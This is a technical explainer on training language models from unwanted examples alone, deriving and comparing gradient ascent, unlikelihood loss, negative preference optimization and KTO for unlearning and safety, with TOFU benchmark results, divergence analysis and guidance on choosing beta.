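# Training Language Models on Dispreferred Examples Alone: Negative Preference Optimization, Distributional Dispreference Optimization and Related Bounded Losses

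## Learning from bad examples alone, and why gradient ascent breaks models

Most language model training raises the probability of desired text. In training on negative examples, a developer supplies prompts with unwanted answers, and training lowers the probability of those answers. Developers usually pair each bad answer with a good one to give the model a target, but sometimes they have only bad answers.

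Models are trained on bad examples alone for two different purposes. Unlearning aims to remove text that a model has memorised, such as somebody's private details or pages of a copyrighted novel. The exact remedy is to retrain the model without that text, but this takes far too much compute for a large model. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed negating the usual training objective on the offending token sequences, which takes much less. Safety work aims to stop harmful answers. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, assumed a team that can collect such answers from user reports and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) but has no budget for people to write good replies to the same prompts.

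Good answers can be unknown or unreliable as well as expensive. In unlearning, the right reply to a question about a person the model is meant to forget is whatever it would have written had it never read about them, and finding that out requires the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. A developer can substitute a stock reply such as "I don't know", but *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained this way tended to give the stock reply to commonsense questions too. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety data often includes good answers, but they deserve little trust because some of the answers that annotators preferred are themselves toxic.

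The two jobs also have different standards for success. Yao and colleagues accepted an unrelated or even nonsensical response to a harmful prompt. Unlearning is stricter, because the model must behave like one that was never trained on the text. In both jobs, the model's answers on other subjects must not get worse, but gradient ascent, the simplest method, damages them.

### Notation, and the loss for a pair of answers

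The *policy* is the language model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. These products get very small, so it is easier to use the *sequence log-probability*, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.6, has a log-probability of about −51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or a probability of roughly one in 10²², which is ordinary for an answer the model might well give.

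Since the raw number means so little, most methods compare it with a *reference model*, a frozen model that is usually a copy of the policy from before training. The *log-ratio* is the difference between the two:

$$r = \log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

The log-ratio r starts at zero when the reference is such a copy. At r = −10, the answer has become about 22,000 times less probable. The *KL divergence* of the policy from the reference model is the average log-ratio over answers drawn from the policy. It measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted, whereas r describes one answer. It is zero only if the two models agree, and swapping them changes its value. In unlearning, the *forget set* is the data whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* is the data on which behaviour should stay the same.

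The losses for negative examples mostly grew out of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find the policy that maximizes reward minus a KL weight times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy under that objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the answer's reward divided by the KL weight, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Solving for the reward shows that it equals the KL weight times the answer's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

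They then assumed, following the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is the logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) of the difference in reward. In the difference the prompt term cancels. Writing r_w for the log-ratio of the preferred answer, r_l for that of the dispreferred one, and beta (β) for what had been the KL weight, they arrived at

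$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta r_w - \beta r_l\right)\right]$$

The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one, and multiplies both by the same factor, β σ(βr_l − βr_w). Once the policy favours the preferred answer by a wide margin, this factor is close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing to the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the factor could make the model degenerate, and gradient ascent on bad answers also lacks it.

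### What gradient ascent does to a softmax

*Gradient ascent* (GA) lowers the log-probability of the negative examples directly. As a loss to minimise it is

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi(y|x)\right]$$

Gradient ascent is meant to undo the model's learning of the forget set by reversing the descent on prediction loss that produced it. However, the loss cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero.

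Gradient ascent pushes hardest on bad answers it has already made unlikely, as a softmax classifier shows. The classifier gives every class a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. (A language model does this at every token, with its vocabulary as the classes.) If p is the probability of the bad class, the derivative of log p with respect to that class's own logit is 1 − p. The push on the logit is therefore only 0.1 when the bad answer is still likely, at p = 0.9, but it rises to 0.99 at p = 0.01 and stays near 1 as p falls further.

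The other logits rise too, each in proportion to its own probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains most, and it keeps gaining long after the bad answer's probability is close to zero. By this calculation, the output ends up concentrated on whichever alternative was most likely at the start. This is only a sketch of what happens inside a language model, where the logits depend on shared weights and cannot be adjusted one at a time. The shared weights probably make things worse, because updates that no longer do anything useful to the bad answer still change the model's answers to everything else.

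Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of classifier to explain the failure. They prove that, for logistic regression with forget examples that overlap little, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point by a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that large language models cannot absorb gradient ascent without damage, though the researchers had expected them to have the capacity. They applied it to OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using harmful answers from a public safety dataset. After about 200 batches, the loss on those answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it gave whitespace or fragments. By then it also answered ordinary factual questions with nonsense, in one case repeating the string "### Answer:" over and over.

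Early in that run, the model still behaved badly even though its loss on the bad answers was very high. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) reports a similar result in small classifiers of handwritten digits. Models unlearned by different methods to the same loss on the forget set still made very different predictions, and all of them could differ substantially from a model retrained without that data. Judging an unlearned model therefore requires comparing outputs.

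### TOFU: a benchmark with a known right answer

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that allows that comparison. Its Task of Fictitious Unlearning covers 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all, from attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations. Because the authors are invented, no model can have seen information about them in its original training, so the experimenter knows exactly where the knowledge came from.

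The experimenter fine-tunes one model on all 200 authors, then tries to make it forget those in the forget set, which holds 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The experimenter also fine-tunes a second copy of the base model, the *retain model*, only on the remaining authors, as an example of perfect forgetting.

*Forget quality* measures how close the unlearned model comes to the retain model. For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability of five wrong answers divided by the probability of a correct one, with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. They use a paraphrase of the correct answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. They then compare the two models' distributions of truth ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest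 gap between the cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then does not detect a difference between the models at the usual threshold.

A model that has gone past the retain model, and now treats the true answers in a way no normally trained model would, scores just as badly on this number as one that remembers everything. The number therefore doesn't measure how little a model knows. It also depends on the amount of data. The smallest forget set (1%) has only 40 questions, and a test on 40 questions misses differences that a test on 400 (10%) would catch, so a pass at 1% is weaker evidence than a pass at 10%.

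*Model utility* measures performance outside the forget set. It uses three groups of questions, on the retained fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts. Each group gets three scores: the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single bad score lowers it sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

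The benchmark is still in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) selects its configurations by forget quality and model utility.

### The collapse on Llama-2

None of the four baseline methods Maini and colleagues tried worked well. Three used gradient ascent, alone or with a term that protects the retain set. On Llama-2-7B with 1% of the authors to forget, forget quality never rose above 0.01. With larger forget sets, some runs reached high forget quality, but the models had become unusable. Models could start producing gibberish after two epochs (passes through the forget set), even when the method had access to retain data. One such model, asked about an author's future plans, began a plausible sentence and ended it with "running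 running running".

Zhang and colleagues tracked the process more closely on the chat version of the same model and called the result *catastrophic collapse*. With 5% of the authors to forget and gradient ascent as the only loss, forget quality improved very briefly and then dropped. Model utility quickly fell to zero, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply and the answers turned to gibberish. At 1%, where they measured after every gradient step, forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then declined drastically. At 5% and 10%, it also peaked but never reached 0.05.

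Forget quality peaks only briefly because it measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retain model. The unlearned model initially contains knowledge that the retain model lacks. Gradient ascent moves it towards the retain model and then past it, because the push never weakens. A developer could try to halt training at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found that its timing varied from run to run with no discernible pattern. Outside the benchmark, no retain model exists, so developers can't compute forget quality to find the peak.

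*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) offers evidence that the fault lies in gradient ascent itself rather than in another part of the recipe, such as the learning rate or the choice of retain data. On TOFU, methods that combined gradient ascent with training on the retain set lost much of their model utility, with both Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B. Replacing only the gradient ascent term with a different loss largely preserved that utility.

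### Three things "bounded" can mean

The natural fix is a "bounded" loss, but the word can refer to any of three properties, and a loss can have some without the others.

- **A floor.** The loss has a finite lower limit. This is all that "bounded loss" strictly means.
- **A fading gradient.** The push on a bad answer shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable.
- **A resting point.** Training settles at some finite set of weights and would stay there however long it ran.

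Gradient ascent on its own has none of these. An older loss has the first two and lacks the resting point. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each token that the model should avoid at a given position, they added the *unlikelihood loss*

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p)$$

where p is the token's probability. They always used it alongside ordinary training on good text. (Rafailov and colleagues use the name "Unlikelihood" for a baseline that they describe only as raising the preferred answer's probability and lowering the dispreferred one's, so the label alone does not settle which formula is meant.)

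This loss has a minimum of zero, which it approaches as p goes to zero. Its derivative with respect to the bad token's logit is p, whereas gradient ascent's is 1 − p. The loss therefore scales the gradient ascent derivative by a *gradient weight* of p/(1 − p), which also goes to zero as p does.

But a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero while its logits are finite. So p and the gradient stay positive, the logit keeps falling, and the loss approaches its floor without reaching it. The difference is how fast this happens, which the table shows for the simplest case, a classifier with two outcomes and one trainable score. Training time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, for very small steps.

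| Fall in the bad outcome's probability | Push at the start, gradient ascent | Push at the start, unlikelihood | Training time, gradient ascent | Training time, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 92 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 902 |
| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.3 | 9,002 |

Under gradient ascent, each tenfold reduction in the probability of a bad example takes about the same number of training steps, whereas under the unlikelihood loss each takes about ten times as many as the one before, so the model practically stops changing. How much this slowdown protects a real model depends on the length of training and the learning rate.

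Training can settle only if the objective as a whole has a minimum. Zhao and colleagues give an example in linear regression, where the gradient ascent loss on the forget set is unbounded below. Adding a loss on the retain set and a small penalty on large model weights gives the combined objective a finite solution, as long as the coefficient on the ascent term stays below a threshold. The more the forget examples differ from the retain data, the lower this threshold is.

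The unlikelihood loss also works poorly when the negative example is a whole answer. Welleck and colleagues apply it token by token, where p can easily be 0.5. But the 100-token answer from earlier has a probability of about one in 10²² before any training, so the gradient weight p/(1 − p) is practically zero from the first step and the model learns almost nothing. For whole answers, the weight should instead depend on how far the answer's probability has fallen from its starting value, which is measured by the log-ratio against a reference model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses this log-ratio, and its loss is derived by removing the preferred answer from DPO.

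## Negative preference optimization: the loss and its gradient

Zhang and colleagues designed NPO as a direct replacement for the gradient ascent loss in unlearning. It uses the same forget set and additionally needs only the reference model's log-probability for each answer. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes NPO as a widely used baseline for unlearning in language models.

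### Deriving the loss from DPO

The DPO loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(βr_w − βr_l). A forget set supplies only dispreferred answers, so Zhang and colleagues delete the preferred answer's term, βr_w, and keep the rest. Writing r for the log-ratio of the forget answer, and putting a factor of 2/β in front, they get

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right)\right]$$

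The two forms are equal because σ(−t) = 1/(1 + eᵗ).

Deleting βr_w is equivalent to setting r_w to zero, so NPO is DPO with an imaginary preferred answer that always keeps its reference probability. Training has no real preferred answer to make more likely, so it can only make the dispreferred answer less likely. Like gradient ascent, the NPO loss does not determine which other answers gain the probability that the dispreferred answer loses.

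The factor 2/β sets the scale of the loss without changing which weights minimise it. Before training, r is zero and each example has a loss of (2/β) log 2, which is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 138.6 at β = 0.01. The loss then falls towards zero, so its values are not comparable between runs with different β. The starting value is a useful check on the code. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and the first loss is not (2/β) log 2, the program is computing the two log-probabilities differently, for example with dropout on for only one of them.

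### The gradient weight

The reference log-probability is a constant, so the gradient of r is simply the gradient of log π(y|x). Differentiating the loss with respect to r and applying the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[W\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\right], \qquad W = \frac{2e^{\beta r}}{1 + e^{\beta r}}$$

Gradient ascent has the same gradient, but with W = 1 throughout. For each bad answer, NPO therefore moves in the same direction as gradient ascent, with a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability has already fallen. The factor of 2 makes W = 1 at r = 0, where training starts, so the first step of NPO is identical to a step of gradient ascent.

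The table gives the weight at two values of beta. Its second column converts r into token probabilities for a 100-token answer, assuming each token starts at a probability of 0.6 and all fall equally.

| Log-ratio r (nats) | Probability of each token | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| −50 | 0.36 | 0.013 | 0.76 |
| −100 | 0.22 | 0.00009 | 0.54 |

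A smaller β lets training lower the answer's probability further before the gradient weight fades. The weight drops to one half when r reaches −(log 3)/β, which is −11 nats at β = 0.1 and −110 nats at β = 0.01. Well beyond that point, it shrinks by a factor of e for every further 1/β nats.

If something else in training raises a bad answer above its reference probability, r becomes positive and the weight exceeds 1, though it can never exceed 2. At β = 0.1 and r = 20, the weight is 1.76. NPO therefore pushes down hardest on the answers the model has become more likely to give, whereas gradient ascent does the opposite.

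NPO gives all the tokens of an answer the same weight, whereas the unlikelihood loss weights each token by its own probability. If a single token becomes almost impossible, r can reach −50 even when the probabilities of the other tokens haven't changed, and NPO then almost stops lowering the probability of any token in the answer.

### What happens at very small and very large beta

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as beta goes to zero. The quickest route is the series for the logarithm near u = 0, which is log(1 + eᵘ) = log 2 + u/2 + u²/8 + … Setting u = βr and multiplying by 2/β gives

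$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta r}\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + r + \frac{\beta r^2}{4} + \dots$$

The first term grows without limit as beta shrinks, but it does not depend on the policy, so it has no effect on training. The terms after r go to zero, leaving only r. The average of r over the forget set is the gradient ascent loss minus a constant, the average reference log-probability. The gradient also approaches that of gradient ascent, since W goes to 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.

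The proof holds r fixed while β shrinks, but in a real run β is fixed and r changes, so NPO resembles gradient ascent less as training proceeds. While |r| is small compared with 1/β, the correction term βr²/4 is negligible and the run looks like gradient ascent. Once the answer's log-probability has fallen by about 1/β nats, the two methods behave differently. The difference comes from the 1 inside the logarithm. Without it, the loss would be 2r, which is gradient ascent at double strength and has no lower bound.

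At the other extreme, a very large β turns the loss into twice r when r is positive and zero when it is negative. Training then stops almost as soon as an answer drops below its reference probability. Some descriptions of NPO are accurate only at this extreme. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes the loss as a penalty on giving forget answers more probability than the reference model does, but uses β = 0.1. At that value, NPO still lowers the probability of an answer at exactly its reference probability as strongly as gradient ascent does.

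### How far one answer falls

A run on a single example shows how much difference the weight makes. Suppose that the gradient of log π(y|x) always has length one and that the steps are very small, so that time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Gradient ascent then lowers r at a constant rate of one nat per unit of time. NPO lowers it at the rate W:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{2e^{\beta r}}{1 + e^{\beta r}}$$

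Writing s = −r for the total fall, separating the variables and integrating from s = 0 gives

$$s + \frac{e^{\beta s} - 1}{\beta} = 2t$$

Early on, both terms on the left are close to s, so s ≈ t, as in gradient ascent. Later the exponential dominates and s ≈ (1/β) log(2βt). Solving the equation numerically gives these falls in nats:

| Training time | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 |
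|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 79 | 29 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 290 | 53 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 528 | 76 | 9.9 |

At time 1,000, gradient ascent has lowered the answer's log-probability by 1,000 nats, while NPO with β = 0.1 has lowered it by about 53. After training ten times longer, the total reduction is 10,000 nats for gradient ascent but only about 76 for NPO.

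Under NPO, the answer's log-probability nevertheless keeps falling. At late times the weight is about 1/(βt), and the sum of 1/t over all future steps is infinite, so the log-probability eventually drops below any given level. The loss is bounded below by zero, but it is positive for every finite r, and a slightly lower r always reduces it. NPO therefore has no finite minimiser as long as the model can make all its bad answers less likely at once, which a large language model almost always can. The fading gradient slows the divergence but does not stop it.

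Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is necessary and perhaps unavoidable, because unlearning is meant to reverse training. They object only to how fast gradient ascent diverges. Whether NPO slows divergence enough depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues report good results for NPO on TOFU, while Duan and colleagues criticise the same formula in safety alignment.

### The divergence theorem

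Zhang and colleagues prove the same contrast between linear and logarithmic growth for many examples at once, in logistic regression with two classes. The model gives each input x a score, the inner product of x with the weights θ, and turns the score into a probability with the logistic function. The forget set has n examples. Training runs for t steps of plain gradient descent with step size η, and the proof needs the following assumptions:

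- The model has at least as many weights as there are forget examples, and the forget inputs are linearly independent.
- The length of every input lies between two fixed positive bounds, and the initial weights are no longer than a third bound.
- The inner product of any two different forget inputs is at most C₀/n in size, for some constant C₀. The inputs are therefore nearly at right angles to each other.
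- For the NPO result, the step size is at most 1.

The distance in the theorem is the length of the vector of changes in the scores of the n forget inputs. Under gradient ascent, this distance after t steps lies between two constant multiples of

$$\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Under NPO it lies between two expressions of the form

$$C\sqrt{n}\,\log\left(\frac{C'\eta t}{n} + 1\right)$$

that differ only in the constant C′. The constants depend on the bounds and, for NPO, on beta. Reaching a given distance takes exponentially more steps with NPO than with gradient ascent.

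The proof closely follows the one-example calculation. Every update is a weighted sum of the forget inputs, so the proof only needs to track their scores. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the other examples together can change the size of one example's update by at most half. Under gradient ascent, each example's own contribution stays between two positive constants, and its score moves by a roughly fixed amount at every step. NPO multiplies that contribution by the gradient weight, which lies between two constant multiples of e^(−βs), where s is now the distance the score has moved. Zhang and colleagues compare the steps with the differential equation ds/dt = Ce^(−βs), whose solution is (1/β) log(βCt + 1).

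Deep networks break several of these conditions. A language model's forget examples are usually related to one another. TOFU, for example, has 20 questions about each author, and an update on one probably affects the others. In logistic regression, an example's input fixes the direction in which it pushes the weights, but in a deep network that direction changes with every update. The length of the gradient can also change, and if it grew while W shrank, their product could shrink much more slowly than the theorem suggests.

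The optimizer also matters. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW for their language model experiments, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the recent size of its gradient. If the gradients of all the forget examples shrink together, this division restores part of the step size. They note that AdamW is insensitive to the scale of a loss. They also lowered the learning rate steadily after the first epoch, which slows any method, but this cannot explain NPO's advantage because gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule.

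The theorem also does not include a retain set. Its distance is computed only from the scores of the forget inputs, so a model could stay close to its starting point on those inputs and still get worse elsewhere. Slow divergence makes collapse less likely, but proving that other abilities survive would require further assumptions about how the retained data relates to the forget set.

### A small experiment with forget and retain data

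To see what happens to retained data, Zhang and colleagues ran a synthetic classification task with 200 forget points and 1,000 retain points in 16 dimensions. Each group comes from a Gaussian distribution, and a noisy logistic rule assigns each point a label of 0 or 1. The two groups follow opposite rules, with forget points more likely to have label 1 and retain points more likely to have label 0. The groups' centres are far apart in one version of the task and identical in the other.

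The classifier passes each point through a fixed random layer of 128 units, followed by 128 trainable weights. The experimenters trained an initial model on all 1,200 points and, as in TOFU, retrained a second one on the retain points alone. They then ran 2,000 steps of each unlearning method from the initial model. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions of the retrained and unlearned models on the forget points (the *forget distance*) and on the retain points (the *retain distance*). Perfect unlearning would bring both to zero. In the version with separate centres, the initial model has a forget distance of 1.70 and a retain distance of 0.02.

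Gradient ascent and NPO were each tested with and without an added loss on the retain set. The other two methods always included that loss. One trained the model to predict random labels on the forget points, the classifier's equivalent of "I don't know", and the other applied DPO with a random label as the preferred answer.

With separate centres, every method except training on random labels brought the forget distance below 0.005 within 1,200 steps. The methods differed in retain distance. It kept growing under gradient ascent, even with the retain loss added, but rose slowly and then stabilised under NPO and DPO with the retain loss. NPO with the retain loss gave the best trade-offs between the two distances, and among the methods that never saw retain data, NPO beat gradient ascent. NPO also came closest to the retrained model in the version with a shared centre. As beta decreased, NPO's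 trajectory in the two distances approached that of gradient ascent, as expected from the small-beta limit.

Measurements of the KL divergence between the initial and unlearned models on the forget points also support the idea that a model can move too far. The best trade-offs occurred at moderately large values. Gradient ascent produced excessive divergence after 1,200 steps. Training on random labels produced too little, which was also associated with poor unlearning.

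As Zhang and colleagues note, the results agree with their theorem, but the experiment falls outside the theorem's conditions because it has 200 forget points and only 128 trainable weights. The results are better evidence that the slowdown also occurs beyond the case they could prove, at least in another small model.

The comparison also used a different learning rate for each method, chosen to keep training stable for the full 2,000 steps. NPO's rate was 10 times that of gradient ascent with separate centres and 500 times with a shared centre. The curves therefore cannot show which method is faster at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues argue that the learning rate mainly affects how many steps a method needs and is less likely to change the trade-off between the two distances.

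### One training step

The code for NPO differs from that for gradient ascent by a few lines. In the sketch below, `logp` sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, excluding the prompt's.

```
# once, before training
for (x, y) in forget_set:
    ref[x, y] = logp(reference_model, x, y)

# every step
r      = logp(policy, x, y) - ref[x, y]
forget = mean((2 / beta) * softplus(beta * r))
retain = next_token_loss(policy, retain_batch)   # optional
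loss   = forget + retain_weight * retain
update the policy by gradient descent on loss
```

The function softplus(t) is log(1 + eᵗ), computed to avoid overflow when t is large. Hager and colleagues used the same formula but applied the two losses in separate steps, taking several steps on retain data after each step on forget data.

The reference model need not stay in memory, because NPO uses only one number per answer from it. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Bronec and Helcl, 2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, also adds a KL penalty on the retain data, which uses the reference model's full distribution over next tokens. That distribution is too large to store for every token, so they train with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Switching those matrices off turns the policy back into the reference model,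 so a second copy is unnecessary.

An alternative is to program the gradient directly. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, minimising W log π(y|x) gives the same gradient as NPO if the program treats W as a constant during differentiation. If the program differentiates W as well, the gradient can have the wrong sign. For an answer with a log-probability of −51 nats, at β = 0.1 and r = 0, the product rule adds 0.05 × (−51) to the correct derivative of 1. The total is −1.55, so gradient descent makes the bad answer more likely.

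### Choosing beta

Published values of β differ by a factor of 100, and the original paper gives little guidance for language models. Zhang and colleagues chose β by grid search in the synthetic task, settling on 1 with separate centres and 10 with a shared one. For TOFU, they give β = 0.1 for DPO and for KTO, another preference method, but no value for NPO. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses β = 0.9 and attributes this default to the original paper, where it does not appear, and to a benchmark for models that handle images and text.

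Part of the spread comes from different definitions of the answer. Beta multiplies r, which can be computed for a class label, a single token or a whole reply. Bronec and Helcl define y as a single token when they write out the loss, as do Liu and colleagues, while Hager and colleagues use the log-probability of the full sequence. The last column of the table shows how far r has to fall before the gradient weight reaches one half.

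| Source | Meaning of y | Beta | Fall in r at half weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, separate centres | Class label | 1 | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, shared centre | Class label | 10 | 0.11 |
| Hager and colleagues | Whole answer | 0.1 | 11 |
| Bronec and Helcl | Token | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Token | 0.9 | 1.2 |

A fall of 2.2 nats takes a single token's probability from 0.6 to 0.07, but spread evenly over a 100-token answer, it takes each token's probability only from 0.6 to 0.59. Anyone who copies β = 0.5 from a loss on tokens into a loss on whole answers will therefore find that the gradient weight halves before the model has changed noticeably. The weight also depends on the reference model. Liu and colleagues used one fine-tuned only on the retain data, so their log-ratios probably started above zero, with weights between 1 and 2. *Simplicity Prevails*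 (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference model altogether.

A practitioner therefore has to tune beta for each task. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) searched over beta values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and retain weights of 1, 2 and 5, and selected settings by the harmonic mean of a memorisation score and a utility score. The best beta also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. In the one-example calculation, βs depends only on βt, so halving beta while doubling the training time doubles the fall.

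How far r should fall depends on the purpose. Hager and colleagues wanted to make a model unsure about easy questions so they could train a small classifier to recognise uncertainty from its internal activations. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, NPO at β = 0.1 left that classifier with a calibration error of 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.230 without unlearning. Gradient ascent, with a low learning rate and early stopping, cut the error to 0.077. They concluded that methods that limit how far a model can move tend to change its uncertainty only modestly. However, they tested few settings, and with a smaller β, NPO's gradient would have taken longer to fade. For unlearning, a rough estimate of how far r should fall is the gap in log-probability per token between the forget answers and similar text the model has never seen, multiplied by the number of tokens in a typical answer. Setting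 β to about one divided by that estimate makes the gradient fade when r has fallen by around the right amount.

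## KTO with undesirable examples only

NPO removes the preferred answer from a loss designed for pairs, whereas Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) does not need pairs. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed it for data in which each answer has a single label, desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A developer with only bad answers can run it using just the undesirable label. But the method assumes both kinds of data, and its reference point behaves differently when the good answers are missing.

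### The full loss and its undesirable half

The name comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. People see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point, and further gains or losses matter less and less as they move away from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to the log-ratio r, with a reference point z₀. They replace Kahneman and Tversky's original curve, which made training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. The loss for one example is

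$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right] & \text{if the answer is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\right] & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. Because 1 − σ(−t) = σ(t), the undesirable half simplifies to

$$L = \lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\right]$$

This loss always lies between 0 and λ_U, so it has a ceiling as well as a floor. NPO has only the floor.

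The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own answers. If training makes a good answer more likely by shifting the whole policy, z₀ also rises and the loss hardly improves. For a bad answer, a higher z₀ makes the gradient fade sooner. At β = 0.1, an answer with log-ratio r = −20 has 42% of the maximum gradient weight if z₀ is 0, but only 7% if z₀ is 20.

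### Estimating the reference point

Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead reuse the answers already in the batch, but give each prompt the answer that belongs to the next one. For a batch of m examples, with the last prompt taking the first answer, the estimate is

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi(y_{i+1}|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}|x_i)}\right)$$

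KTO estimates the KL divergence from mismatched answers because the correctly matched ones are often deliberately good or bad examples, with unusually large log-ratios. It clamps the average over mismatched answers at zero because that average can be negative, while a KL divergence cannot. Clamping biases the estimate upwards but reduces its variance.

The program treats the estimate as a constant when it computes gradients. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this to make training more stable, since z₀ serves only to control where the loss flattens out. It also matters when training uses only bad answers, because raising z₀ then lowers the loss. If gradients flowed through a positive estimate, the optimizer could reduce the loss by making the mismatched pairs more likely, which would train the model to respond to each prompt with a bad answer to a different one.

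### When every answer in the batch is bad

In a negative-only run, all the mismatched answers are bad answers too. Training lowers their probability after their own prompts, and some of that reduction probably carries over to other prompts, especially if the bad answers resemble each other. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention this effect as a reason why the estimate may be too low. With no good answers to offset it, the average should tend to fall below zero, and the clamp then returns exactly zero. That leaves a plain sigmoid of the log-ratio:

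$$L = \lambda_U\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\beta r)\right]$$

This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. It would be wrong if training made bad answers less likely after their own prompts but more likely after others. A developer can check by logging the estimate of z₀ during the run, or can set z₀ to zero from the start, which also saves a forward pass. Ethayarajh and colleagues accept this shortcut when the reference model has already been trained on the desirable answers. Otherwise they consider the estimate necessary, but that advice is for data with both desirable and undesirable examples.

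In a negative-only run, the fading of the gradient depends on clamping z₀ at zero. Suppose the log-probabilities of the bad answers have fallen by 50 nats after their own prompts and by 40 nats after mismatched ones. Without the clamp, z₀ would be −40 and r − z₀ only −10, so at β = 0.1 the gradient weight would still be 79% of its maximum. With the clamp, it is 2.7%. If both had fallen equally, the unclamped weight would have stayed at its maximum, and the method would amount to gradient ascent with a smaller step.

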